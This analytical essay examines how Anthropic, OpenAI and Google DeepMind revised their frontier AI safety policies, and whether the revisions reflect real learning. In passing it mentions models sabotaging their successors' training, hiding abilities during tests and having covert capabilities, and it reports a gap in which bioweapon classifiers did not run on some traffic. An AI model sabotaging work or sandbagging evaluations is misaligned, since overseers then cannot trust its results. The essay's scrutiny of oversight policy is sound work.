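The additions include a category for sabotage, which covers models that have wide access inside a company and might, for example, interfere with the training of their successors. This extends the policy to a danger that earlier versions handled less directly. For this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. The demand for a strong argument that the models won't commit sabotage is again among the recommendations, so the ledger lists the category as disclosure rather than as a tighter rule.

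The Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Version 3.0 also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. This check is not in the ledger because Williams and Freund list it among the governance commitments that Anthropic kept. The check covers only procedure, so the company could pass while making a bad decision about a model.

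Version 3.0 tightened some duties. Anthropic promised to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals did, whereas the old policy let it lower them in some circumstances. If it wants to go ahead with a model largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the Risk Report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

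### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic rewrote the AI research threshold twice more in the next five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set it at the point where the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or where automation could plausibly double the rate of AI progress. A note to the policy explains doubling with an example. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, they advance by a factor of nine. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress, a factor of 81, in one year.

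Version 3.1 compared the actual rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate ever seen without such help. The difference matters if human-led progress slows down. Suppose people alone would now advance at half their former pace, and AI tools restore the former pace. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, which would seem to count under version 3.1, but Anthropic says it does not cross the threshold under version 3.4.

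Its reason is that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace is not strong evidence of coming acceleration. The argument is coherent, but accepting it still postpones every duty that depends on the threshold, including the required outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports.

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons became stricter in one way and looser in another. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help, for instance, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough, so the threshold covers more weapons. But instead of just providing significant help, the model must now be able to stand in for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic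 says the new wording follows the threat more closely. Nobody can tell from the wording alone which version's threshold a given model would cross first.

Some of the remaining edits change who reviews or reads the Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required separate internal reviewers to comment on each report, while the later text calls only for comprehensive internal feedback. Version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, where previously all staff with regular clearance did. Anthropic attributes this change to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The same version requires the company to disclose when it has redacted something, which it had already done in its previous report, so the new duty required no change in practice.

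Anthropic's practice can also become stricter without a change to the RSP. In November 2026 the company paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed a training run by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), its chief executive, called such steps voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and hoped to formalize them over time. Until that happens, they shouldn't be counted as changes to the rules.

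### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's main changes are harder to classify as tightening or loosening. Removing the low and medium grades barely loosened the rules, because those grades had never prevented a release, but outsiders may have lost an early sign that a model was becoming more dangerous.

The new framework lets OpenAI release a model with High capability if its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. The old policy also allowed the release of a model that was highly capable without safeguards, because its limit applied to the grade after safeguards. Those safeguards had to bring the model down to a medium grade on a published scale, while under the new framework OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is sufficiently small. Whether the new test is looser depends on who makes that judgement and how.

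OpenAI added Safeguards Reports, which record how it designed and tested its protections, for internal reviewers to consider before a release. It also created research categories for dangers it would study without yet setting thresholds, such as models that hide their abilities during tests. This is a gain for dangers the first framework had ignored. But OpenAI also moved some of what it had previously graded as a model's ability to act on its own into these categories, which is a step down for those abilities. The one revision does not plainly tighten any duty, although OpenAI did tighten its practices in August 2026 after the Hugging Face attack.

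### Exchanging duties for disclosure

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of RSP 3.0, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment, but became more positive as they studied it. They think the Risk Reports and the Roadmap help compensate for what Anthropic removed.

A binding duty, however, holds a model back if the safeguards aren't ready, while a duty to disclose holds nothing back until somebody acts on the disclosure. Suppose Anthropic published a Risk Report saying that a model posed an unacceptable risk and that the company would release it anyway. Under the old policy, it would have had to stop, invoke an exception or publicly break its word. Under the new one, it could comply fully, and the public would be safer only if employees, customers or legislators read the report and made the company change course.

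Williams and Freund see this problem. They write that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act, and that a worrying Risk Report would not have the same effect. The commitment's removal bothers them less than it bothers others because they already thought a pause unlikely and because the promise had always had an exception. They prefer that Anthropic drop the promise and say why, rather than pause and fall behind, or keep the promise and use the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its own models added.

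This compares the new policy with what Anthropic would probably have done under the old one, rather than with what it had promised. How much the company gave up then depends on how likely it was to keep its word, which nobody can now find out. A reader who thought there was a 5% chance that Anthropic would pause when required can conclude that little was lost, and may reasonably see the Risk Reports as a good exchange. If the reader put the chance at 50%, it isn't obvious that any amount of reporting makes up for the loss.

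The disclosures do have some substance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its assessment of misaligned models into numbered claims and includes a section on the argument's limitations, one of which is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Risk Reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

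The Roadmap has also led to work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system. A nonbinding public goal can evidently get work done, but Anthropic chose this goal, ran the comparison and declared success itself.

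Williams and Freund's main remaining worry is that the new measures rely largely on Anthropic's reports about itself, with outside review compulsory only in narrow conditions. They also fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They argue that if the problem really is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

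They suggest some binding duties that Anthropic could have accepted without falling far behind a rival, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of ability. A company that dropped a promise only because it couldn't keep it alone would have good reason to replace it with promises it could keep. Anthropic did some of this, but most of what it offered instead was information. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its earlier promises, but says it still broke them. In a companion post, thezvi calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

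Disclosure therefore shouldn't count as offsetting looser duties. Outsiders can see more of what the company is doing, but for now they have a weaker promise to hold it to.

### What a lopsided record proves

The main objection to the direction test is that an honest company may have mostly one kind of mistake to find. Suppose a developer reports eight lessons and seven of them loosen its rules. If each lesson has the same chance *p* of being a loosening one, and the lessons are independent, the probability of exactly seven is

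8 × *p*⁷ × (1 − *p*)

For a company that learns without bias, *p* is 50% if the first draft was equally likely to be too strict or too weak at each point, and 80% if each error had an 80% chance of making the draft too strict. A rationalizing company might loosen rules 95% of the time and tighten them occasionally for appearances. These percentages are invented, as in the earlier example, and the last column again starts from 50% confidence that the company learned.

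| Company | Chance that a lesson loosens | Chance of 7 out of 8 | Confidence in learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns, balanced first draft | 50% | 3% | 10% |
| Learns, over-strict first draft | 80% | 34% | 55% |
| Rationalizes | 95% | 28% | |

The same record is strong evidence of rationalization if the first draft was balanced, but weak evidence of learning if the draft was too strict. A reader who can't decide between those two views of the draft ends up about 40% confident that the developer was learning, slightly less than before. The record favours learning only if at least about 76% of the draft's errors made it too strict.

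The one lesson that tightens a rule affects the comparison most. If the first draft was too strict, a learner is four times as likely as the rationalizer to report a tightening lesson, and only slightly less likely to report a loosening one. The probability that all eight lessons would loosen rules is 17% for the learner and 66% for the rationalizer, so if they all had, even a reader convinced that the draft was too strict should become suspicious.

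Anthropic's mix of tighter and looser rules doesn't rule out rationalization. Of the 22 changes that tightened or loosened a duty, 16 loosened one. The imagined rationalizer would produce that split about once in 2,000 tries, while a learner with an over-strict draft would produce it 13% of the time. Those odds would almost rule out rationalization, but the imagined rationalizer is too crude. One who added enough easy duties to loosen only 75% of the time would produce the same split 18% of the time. The changes also aren't independent, since Anthropic made several of them in a single rewrite for the same stated reason.

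A better test is which of the tighter duties could delay a product. The strongest candidates are the thresholds Anthropic added in versions 2.0 and 2.1, but version 3.0 reversed much of both additions. It removed the lower threshold for AI research. The threshold for help to state weapons programmes had called for safeguards beyond ASL-3, whereas for novel weapons Anthropic now promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses. The remaining tighter duties mostly concern procedure or safeguards the company already had. Board approval could stop a release, but it applies only in limited circumstances. On the rules that matter most, the record leans further towards loosening than the overall count of 16 to 6.

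### Was the first RSP too strict?

Whether loosened rules reflect real learning depends partly on how strict the first draft was. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, says the original RSP was over-ambitious. Williams and Freund report that he stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took and claims that no one can currently reach the highest level of security on RAND's scale. If he is right, an honest company would find mostly over-strict rules at the upper levels. As thezvi notes, Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. He therefore had no early promises of his own to defend, but it was also easier for him to call them a mistake than it would have been for the people who made them.

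Other critics had called the first RSP too weak because it left important limits vague and gave Anthropic too much room to interpret its own rules. Williams and Freund support part of this complaint when they observe that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. A company can't learn from experience that an undefined standard is too demanding, though it can learn that it doesn't know how to meet one.

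Google DeepMind is a rough comparison. Its first framework contained no plain promise to pause, and the main change in each later version has been an addition, such as the threshold for harmful manipulation. This is consistent with the idea that a company's starting point largely determines whether its lessons tighten or loosen its rules. It does not show that Google DeepMind was less biased, because the company had promised little that it could later take back.

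Karnofsky and the critics also differ in how they measure strictness. He considers what one company can carry out while its rivals press ahead, whereas they consider what would keep the risk low. Anthropic addresses the critics' question in version 3.0, where it presents its industry-wide recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. Those recommendations still include security at roughly RAND Level 4 and strong arguments for safety. thezvi draws the natural conclusion that anything less is, by definition, not enough.

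The old commitments were not too strict by that standard, but Anthropic found them too burdensome to keep on its own. The 80% assumption in the example is reasonable for a lesson like this about competition and burden. It would be much harder to defend if Anthropic were claiming to have learned that its models needed less protection than it had thought in 2023.

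## Whether outsiders had predicted the problems in 2023

In 2026 Anthropic said that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Readers can check whether others had predicted this by looking at what people wrote in 2023, when the company had barely begun to run its policy. If critics had already described the problem in public, "we learned" may mean that the company came to accept their argument rather than that it found new evidence.

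An earlier prediction doesn't prove rationalization. Alder, the imagined firm that changed its rule because of its test results, could have learned from those results even if a critic had warned it on the day it made its promise. But Birch, which wanted to protect a product launch, could have taken its excuse from the same warning. An explanation that anyone could have copied from a 2023 blog post is about as easy to give when it is false as when it is true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A prediction matters more if it came from the people now reporting the lesson, because later evidence can't have caused a belief they already held.

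### The texts and their dates

Most of the relevant texts appeared within about six weeks of the first RSP in September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week after that first RSP. The post explained the general idea behind such policies, which METR had developed with Karnofsky and others.

METR edited the post on 26 October after feedback from readers, so anyone crediting it with foresight needs to check the original wording. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a discussion page, preserves the original opening, which said that adopting such a policy should be a strong and reliable signal that a developer would notice when continuing had become too dangerous and would react appropriately. The edited version says only that it "should ideally" be a signal of how likely the developer is to do so. Its introduction also says that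 METR expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient. METR weakened its claims within a month in response to criticism, before anyone had much experience to report.

The passage on competitors, which matters most here, was in the post before the edit. Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, attacked it on 25 October in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted under the name simeon_c (2023). Other critics and defenders wrote around the time of the UK government's AI Safety Summit at the start of November.

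OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks later, so both companies could have read this debate before they committed themselves to anything.

### The danger of hindsight

People who know how something ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The averages for a Gurkha victory were 21% among people who weren't told the result and 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still overestimated the likelihood of the outcome he had told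 them.

A reader in 2026 can easily mistake a vague worry in a 2023 blog post for a precise forecast because the worry came true. It helps to use only texts from the time, and to ask what evidence would have shown each author to be wrong. Failed predictions also have to count. People who revise a policy, meanwhile, are tempted to remember having had more doubts than they did.

Some outsiders saw little wrong with the first RSP. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, a review of what companies had told the UK government before the summit, gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. It praised Anthropic as the only company that had published a scaling policy. Anthropic lost points mainly on controls over training data, because it seemed to have thought the government was asking only about users' data. Reviews like this one count against the claim that "everybody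 knew" about the problems in 2023.

### Ambiguous thresholds

METR itself warned that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constant false alarms. Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind these policies, defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He liked that Anthropic had named concrete results that would trigger ASL-3, but called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary".

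Campos made a more exact complaint about Anthropic's statement that a model in the ASL-3 category was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, asking whether that meant one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand. He also questioned a sample threshold from ARC Evals, based on whether a model could make most people with a life sciences degree as capable of developing a bioweapon as specialists with doctorates. He asked whether it would be acceptable if only 10% of those people became that capable. He proposed defining the acceptable risk first, for instance a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, and then choosing tests to match. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compared the first RSP with UK government guidance, also put verifiable risk thresholds among its top recommendations.

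These critics predicted arguments over where a threshold lay. Anthropic later reported a narrower problem, a zone of ambiguity in which tests could show neither that a model's risk was low nor that it was high. Two readers of METR's post came closer to predicting this. One warned that, without a fundamental breakthrough, tests could show that a model was dangerous but never that it was safe. Another expected most people to find correctly calibrated standards too cautious, which would make it hard to win support for them. Together, the two comments describe much of the difficulty, though neither reader said how long it would last.

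In its passage on competitors, METR assumed that the evidence would be clear. It imagined a company telling its board and the authorities that there were "immediate (not future hypothetical)" catastrophic risks. Karnofsky now says this language reflected an overestimate of how much the world would learn from the tests.

There is also good evidence that some insiders did not expect the ambiguity. In 2023 an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the RSP wrote that fine-tuning and careful engineering could make tests of a model's abilities reliable and robust. A reader objected that people kept finding new and unpredictable ways to get more out of a model. The researcher conceded that the statement was probably too strong, but still thought the problem was "not that bad". The researcher had no reason in 2023 to feign confidence as support for an excuse three years later. The exchange supports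 Anthropic's claim that the ambiguity exceeded expectations, at least for this researcher.

### Undefined levels and the unrung bell

In its first RSP, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it had a model at ASL-3. It explained that definitions written earlier "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this promise an IOU in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, written after the summit. He wanted at least a list of signs that a model might have reached ASL-4, and he pictured the company stopping work until it had written the promised definition.

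Mowshowitz correctly predicted that the debt would cause trouble, but not what would happen when it came due. Anthropic dropped the duty in version 2.1 of the RSP instead of stopping work. To protect against this, he had also suggested outside oversight whenever a company walked back a commitment, though he saw no need for it when a company strengthened its policy.

Others doubted that the RSP would ever make Anthropic stop. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judged most of the UK government's requests to be fine. But he called it a "clear recipe for disaster" for developers to scale up by default while even the most conscientious gave only vague conditions for stopping. He preferred that developers not scale further unless they could point to a specific need to do so.

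Mowshowitz's most impressive prediction concerns a clause that few people discussed. If a test raised an alarm about a model, the clause let Anthropic investigate, conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and carry on. Mowshowitz worried that this would make alarms too tempting to dismiss. He also pointed out the opposite danger, that if people can't cancel an alarm, they "will try to avoid ringing it".

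Karnofsky reported almost exactly this in 2026, describing enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think the pressure had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. An outsider had worked out the incentive from the text of the policy, but only someone inside could report that the pressure had built up and how strong it felt.

### Competition

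The authors of the idea foresaw the problem of competition and wrote a procedure for it. METR warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could, which could make these policies useless or even harmful. It suggested that a developer reserve the right to continue, in some scenarios, on these terms:

1. The developer believes that the risks from other developers' continued scaling are unacceptably high.
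2. It has exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation.
3. It keeps working with governments on immediate limits that would apply to every developer, itself included.
4. It tells its employees, its board and the authorities that it is using the exception and that its own scaling is no longer safe.
5. It remains accountable for the decision to proceed.

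Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said it killed commitments. He argued that every developer thinks of itself as one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. He also thought the duty to inform the authorities was flawed, because if a government is so inattentive that a company has to protect the world, a warning from that company is unlikely to restrain anybody.

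Mowshowitz agreed that companies should not have such a clause. He accepted that racing ahead might be right in an extreme enough situation, but thought a company should then have to violate its own policy openly and accept the consequences. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper written when ARC Evals had only announced plans to study scaling policies, had already discussed how developers could avoid this choice by pausing together if one of them discovered a dangerous model.

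Anthropic can't have learned after 2023 that competition might override its promise, because its first RSP already contained a weaker version of the exception. Campos noticed it at the time and was glad it was weaker. At most, the company could have learned that the pressure was stronger or would arrive sooner than it had thought. Karnofsky doesn't claim even that, since he never counted on careful companies slowing down alone. He also wrote in 2026 that his pessimism about regulation wasn't new.

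Anthropic also departed from METR's procedure by removing its rule before the danger was real. METR expected a developer to keep the rule until then and announce an exception. Karnofsky's reason is that using the exception in today's political climate would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. Campos had made a similar point about inattentive governments, but used it to argue against having the exception at all.

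### Can one firm meet the higher requirements alone?

The safeguards that Anthropic now only recommends to the whole industry include protection against theft by states and a strong argument that a model is safe. While praising Anthropic's policy in 2023, Christiano wrote that he expected such protection to be "extremely difficult to achieve" and that such an argument would require new science.

According to Karnofsky's later account, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve such strong protection in that time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. The strongest security would probably also need help from the national security community. Some of the dangers from models that might act against their developers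 may appear only in very advanced systems, and nobody can schedule the research that would deal with them.

All of this explains why the safeguards might not be ready, but it doesn't justify dropping Anthropic's pause commitment, which was meant for that situation. METR had said in 2023 that some abilities would require protection "very far from what can be achieved today", and that a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely until the science had advanced enough to provide it.

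Missing safeguards justify Anthropic's weaker promise only if pausing alone would do little good or make things worse. Karnofsky defends this premise by arguing that a company that paused now would look deluded and encourage its rivals, though he can imagine future circumstances in which pausing alone would be right. His argument is about competitors and politics, so the lesson that one firm can't do it alone depends on the lesson about competition, which has the weakest claim to be new.

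### What Karnofsky already believed

The test is harder for Karnofsky to pass because he foresaw one of the problems himself. In 2026 he recalled that when he first promoted these policies, he already thought protecting model weights from states would be unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the requirement anyway because he wanted to establish that such security was desirable and get people working towards it, then "figure something out" if time ran short and no regulation had come.

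His writing from the time largely supports this memory. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10%, and said that in that case it was "not realistic to have sufficient protective measures" in time. He said information security could take years to build up, though he did not single out theft by states. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

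He therefore could not have learned from Anthropic's experience that the highest safeguards were unachievable on a short schedule. He could have learned that the schedule was in fact short, which had been only a possibility in 2023, but he would have learned this from the progress of AI, not from running the policy.

Karnofsky had also said publicly that he expected revisions. He liked the idea of somebody making a first attempt at rules that were hard to design, then learning from the attempt's shortcomings. But the changes he described at the time would have made the rules stricter. He wrote that people could agree on some conditions for a pause without agreeing that these were the only ones, and could revise them later. He also expected regulation to end up tougher than anything companies imposed on themselves.

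He does say he didn't expect people to treat the policies as hard commitments that would be very difficult to change, and he holds Anthropic responsible for giving that impression. METR also helped create it. Its original post called such a policy a strong and reliable signal that a developer would react appropriately to danger, and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing and language. Readers who thought the policies were binding understood them much as their promoters had first described them.

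### Slow governments

Hardly anybody in this debate thought voluntary policies would be enough. Karnofsky warned that regulation "might take a very long time to come". Christiano thought a global pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk. Campos said that dangerous models would arrive too soon for governments to keep updating their rules, and that RSP supporters were relying on such updates without showing they were realistic.

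A reader replied under Campos's post that this was the real disagreement and that Campos had given it only a short paragraph. The reader argued that chances to pass laws would keep arising in rapid succession as AI became more important to the economy, and that modest early rules would make better ones easier to enact. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive presented the RSP as a prototype for regulation in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) and hoped that governments would turn the best parts of such policies into testing and auditing regimes.

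The table sets the later lessons beside the closest predictions.

| Lesson reported later | Closest prediction in 2023 | How precise it was | Reply at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds are ambiguous | METR doubted that tests could avoid both missed warnings and false alarms; readers said tests could not prove safety | Right about the difficulty, silent on how long it would last | Careful engineering can make tests reliable |
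| Declaring a threshold crossed is too costly | Mowshowitz said people would avoid ringing a bell they could not un-ring | Very precise about the incentive | None found |
| One firm can't achieve the highest safeguards | Christiano expected security against states to be extremely difficult; Karnofsky thought a few years too short | Precise, but not about one firm acting alone | Start now and pause if necessary |
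| Competition undermines commitments | METR wrote an exception for it; Campos said the exception would kill commitments | Very precise | Limit the exception and use it openly |
| Governments move slowly | Campos saw too little time to update rules | General | New chances to legislate will keep arising |
| Higher levels are hard to define | Mowshowitz called ASL-4 an IOU | Precise about the gap, wrong about the pause | Early definitions would not last |

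### Misses on both sides

The critics also got things wrong. Campos didn't expect companies to adopt ambitious policies without government intervention, given their record. Yet Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place without a government forcing it to. Karnofsky says the work on stopping misuse involved teams across the company, and that Anthropic would have achieved less without something like the RSP. Campos could answer that ASL-3 was never ambitious by his standard, since he thought states could probably still steal the models, but a strict enough definition of "ambitious" would make his forecast impossible to refute.

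Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that the RSP named no real condition for stopping, because Anthropic was confident that it could carry out the security measures it had listed. On at least one reading, those measures proved harder than the critics had expected. According to Karnofsky, some people at Anthropic believed that ASL-3 required the company to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Version 2.2 later excluded such insiders from the standard.

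These critics feared that governments would copy a weak policy, or that companies would use up limited political attention. None flatly predicted that no law would follow. Some governments have since begun to require frameworks, which supports those who expected voluntary policies to lead to laws. But Karnofsky concedes that lawmakers have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances. The critics were mostly right about what the laws would contain. Nobody can show whether stricter laws would have passed if the RSP had never existed.

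Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported in 2023 that several answers were above 1%, going up to 5%. Humanity's survival is only weak evidence against these estimates, because even someone who believed the highest one would have given humanity a 95% chance of surviving the first year.

The defenders also got things wrong. The Anthropic researcher who trusted the tests described a future in which governments turned the companies' policies into binding regulation in time to block dangerous training runs. Christiano praised the RSP for naming concrete results that would trigger ASL-3, but when Anthropic activated ASL-3, its test results had not settled whether the model required it.

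### When a predicted problem is still news

Anthropic's best reply is that a company can't tell from a warning how large a problem will be. A company that hears twenty objections to a policy can't act on all of them, and some will prove unimportant. It may reasonably try the policy and see which objections matter.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tests give inconclusive results 80% of the time if a threshold is inherently ambiguous and 30% of the time if it isn't. A company that starts out thinking there is a 30% chance of inherent ambiguity will raise its estimate to 89% after three inconclusive rounds. It could sensibly have adopted the threshold before the tests and replaced it afterward, even if a critic had predicted everything. A company that privately started at 95% would end up above 99%. It would have learned almost nothing from the tests, so something else must explain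 why it changed its rule when it did.

This reply works well for ambiguous thresholds, because Anthropic could not have known from METR's doubts in 2023 that even a long laboratory trial would leave the question open. At least one outsider also thought people had learned something since then. A later commenter on METR's post wrote that it had "since become clear" that nobody knew how to write a policy that was predictably neither far too aggressive nor very weak.

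The reply works less well for competition. The situation Anthropic feared had not arisen, so the company had no new measurement of competitive pressure. It already had the argument in 2023 and gave it more weight in 2026.

At the summit, Amodei called the RSP a first attempt that was "almost certainly imperfect" and said that Anthropic expected to learn a vast amount from carrying it out. This was candid, but too general to show how much the company expected to go wrong. It is consistent with any later revision, in either direction and for any reason. If Anthropic had written down in 2023 how likely it thought each problem was, readers could now see which expectations the evidence had changed. It could still do this for the goals and thresholds in its current policy.

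## Whether the claims are specific enough to check

Amodei's remark that the first RSP was "almost certainly imperfect" and OpenAI's 2025 statement that it had "learned a great deal" are too general to check. A claim that a particular test went wrong on a particular date is riskier, because someone may be able to disprove it.

### Five marks of a checkable lesson

A lesson becomes easier to check as it gains these marks:

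1. It names an event, such as a round of tests.
2. It gives a number or a date.
3. It states an expectation that failed.
4. It names a source outside the company.
5. Readers can tell what result would have counted against it.

Alder, the imagined firm that changed its rule because of its tests, could earn all five marks in a short paragraph. It could report that in March its biologists disagreed on 22 of the 40 answers they graded, when it had expected them to disagree on five. It could add that a university team, which it names, graded the same answers and disagreed on 20, and that it would have kept the threshold if both groups had disagreed on fewer than ten. The statement "Thresholds proved more ambiguous than we expected" would earn only the mark for a failed expectation.

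The marks don't show that a lesson is true or that it caused the change. Birch could accurately report the same 40 answers even if its real reason for dropping the promise was to protect a product launch. Numbers are the easiest mark to supply, since a communications team can find one for almost anything. The fifth mark is the most useful, because whether a developer learned from the evidence depends on what it would have done if the evidence had been different.

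The table lists grades for eleven claims. A claim gets the fifth mark if a reader can work out what result would contradict it, even if the company doesn't state that result.

| Claim | Event | Number or date | Failed expectation | Outside source | Contrary result | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: tests finished three days late | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Anthropic, October 2024: tests left out basic techniques | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
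| Anthropic, October 2024: no tests designed for the safety margin in one area | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Anthropic, October 2024: new autonomy tasks without a policy update | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Anthropic, May 2024: about 8% of staff on security-related work | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Anthropic, February 2026: ASL-3 activated in May 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 3 |
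| Anthropic, February 2026: biological tests leave a zone of ambiguity | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Anthropic, February 2026: RAND's Level 5 is not yet possible | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| OpenAI, April 2025: "learned a great deal" | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| OpenAI, April 2025: faster model updates need faster tests | No | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: lessons from earlier versions | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

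No claim earns all five marks, and only the one about RAND names an outside source.

### The lapses of October 2024

Anthropic described its four lapses in two places. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) has a short version, and Anthropic's page of policy updates covers each lapse and its remedy.

Anthropic said that the teams whose tests finished late had used the three extra days to get better results from the model. The second lapse concerned tests of whether a model could act on its own. The first RSP listed some placeholder tasks, and Anthropic replaced them without updating the policy. It thought the old wording might have required an update, and it removed the ambiguity from the policy. It said the new tasks better measured work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

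The basic techniques missing from some tests included chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic began tracking such gaps. Finally, its tests in one area, which it didn't name, were not designed to show the sixfold safety margin, so it had relied on rough predictions.

These details let readers catch a discrepancy between Anthropic's account and an employee's. In the short version, Anthropic said that standard techniques might have produced "slightly better model performance" on some tests. In the longer version, it said the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. When a reader of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion page, doubted this, a member of Anthropic's stress-testing team replied that there had been "significant under-elicitation". The employee explained that the model was far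 enough from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have shown it crossing them.

"Slightly" and "significant" are hard to reconcile. Anthropic could have settled the matter by publishing the scores with and without the missing techniques, but it described the limitations only in an internal report. Readers found the problem because the company had named the techniques, and they could not have found it if the company had said only that its testing had room for improvement.

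Precise wording can also help clear a company of an accusation. On the same page, a critic argued that Anthropic had quietly redefined a threshold that a model would cross by completing half of a set of autonomy tasks. Another reader compared the first RSP with Anthropic's later test report and concluded that the company hadn't clearly changed its policy. The reader did think Anthropic had either used a poor test or failed to say that it found the tasks easy. The critic apologized and corrected their public statements.

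### Security staff and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2024, Anthropic said that around 8% of its employees were working on "security-adjacent areas" and that it expected the share to grow. It didn't define those areas or give the number of employees. Five months later, version 2.0 of the RSP estimated that ASL-3 security would take roughly 5-10% of employees. A reader of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noticed that the company was already within that range, so it apparently didn't expect to need a larger share. Anthropic may have based the range on the work required or on the staff it already had. The range doesn't show which, but readers couldn't have raised the question if Anthropic hadn't published it.

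Some evidence against the claim about ASL-3 has since emerged. In February 2026, Anthropic listed the ASL-3 safeguards among its successes and said they had proved feasible at reasonable cost. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

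Anthropic was therefore reporting a success while this gap was still open. The people involved were contractors rather than the general public, which limits the danger, and Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in a Risk Report. Customers could have tested the classifiers in Anthropic's products, but no outsider could have seen that the classifiers were missing from a separate stream of traffic. In February, then, readers could check only part of a fairly specific claim.

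### Accounts without an example

In its April 2025 account, OpenAI didn't name a test that had surprised it, an expert who had changed its mind, or a rule that had failed. It did list six models and products for which it had published safety findings, including GPT-4o and o1. Readers could search those findings for experiences that might have prompted the revision, but they would be guessing, because OpenAI didn't link its new rules to any of the findings.

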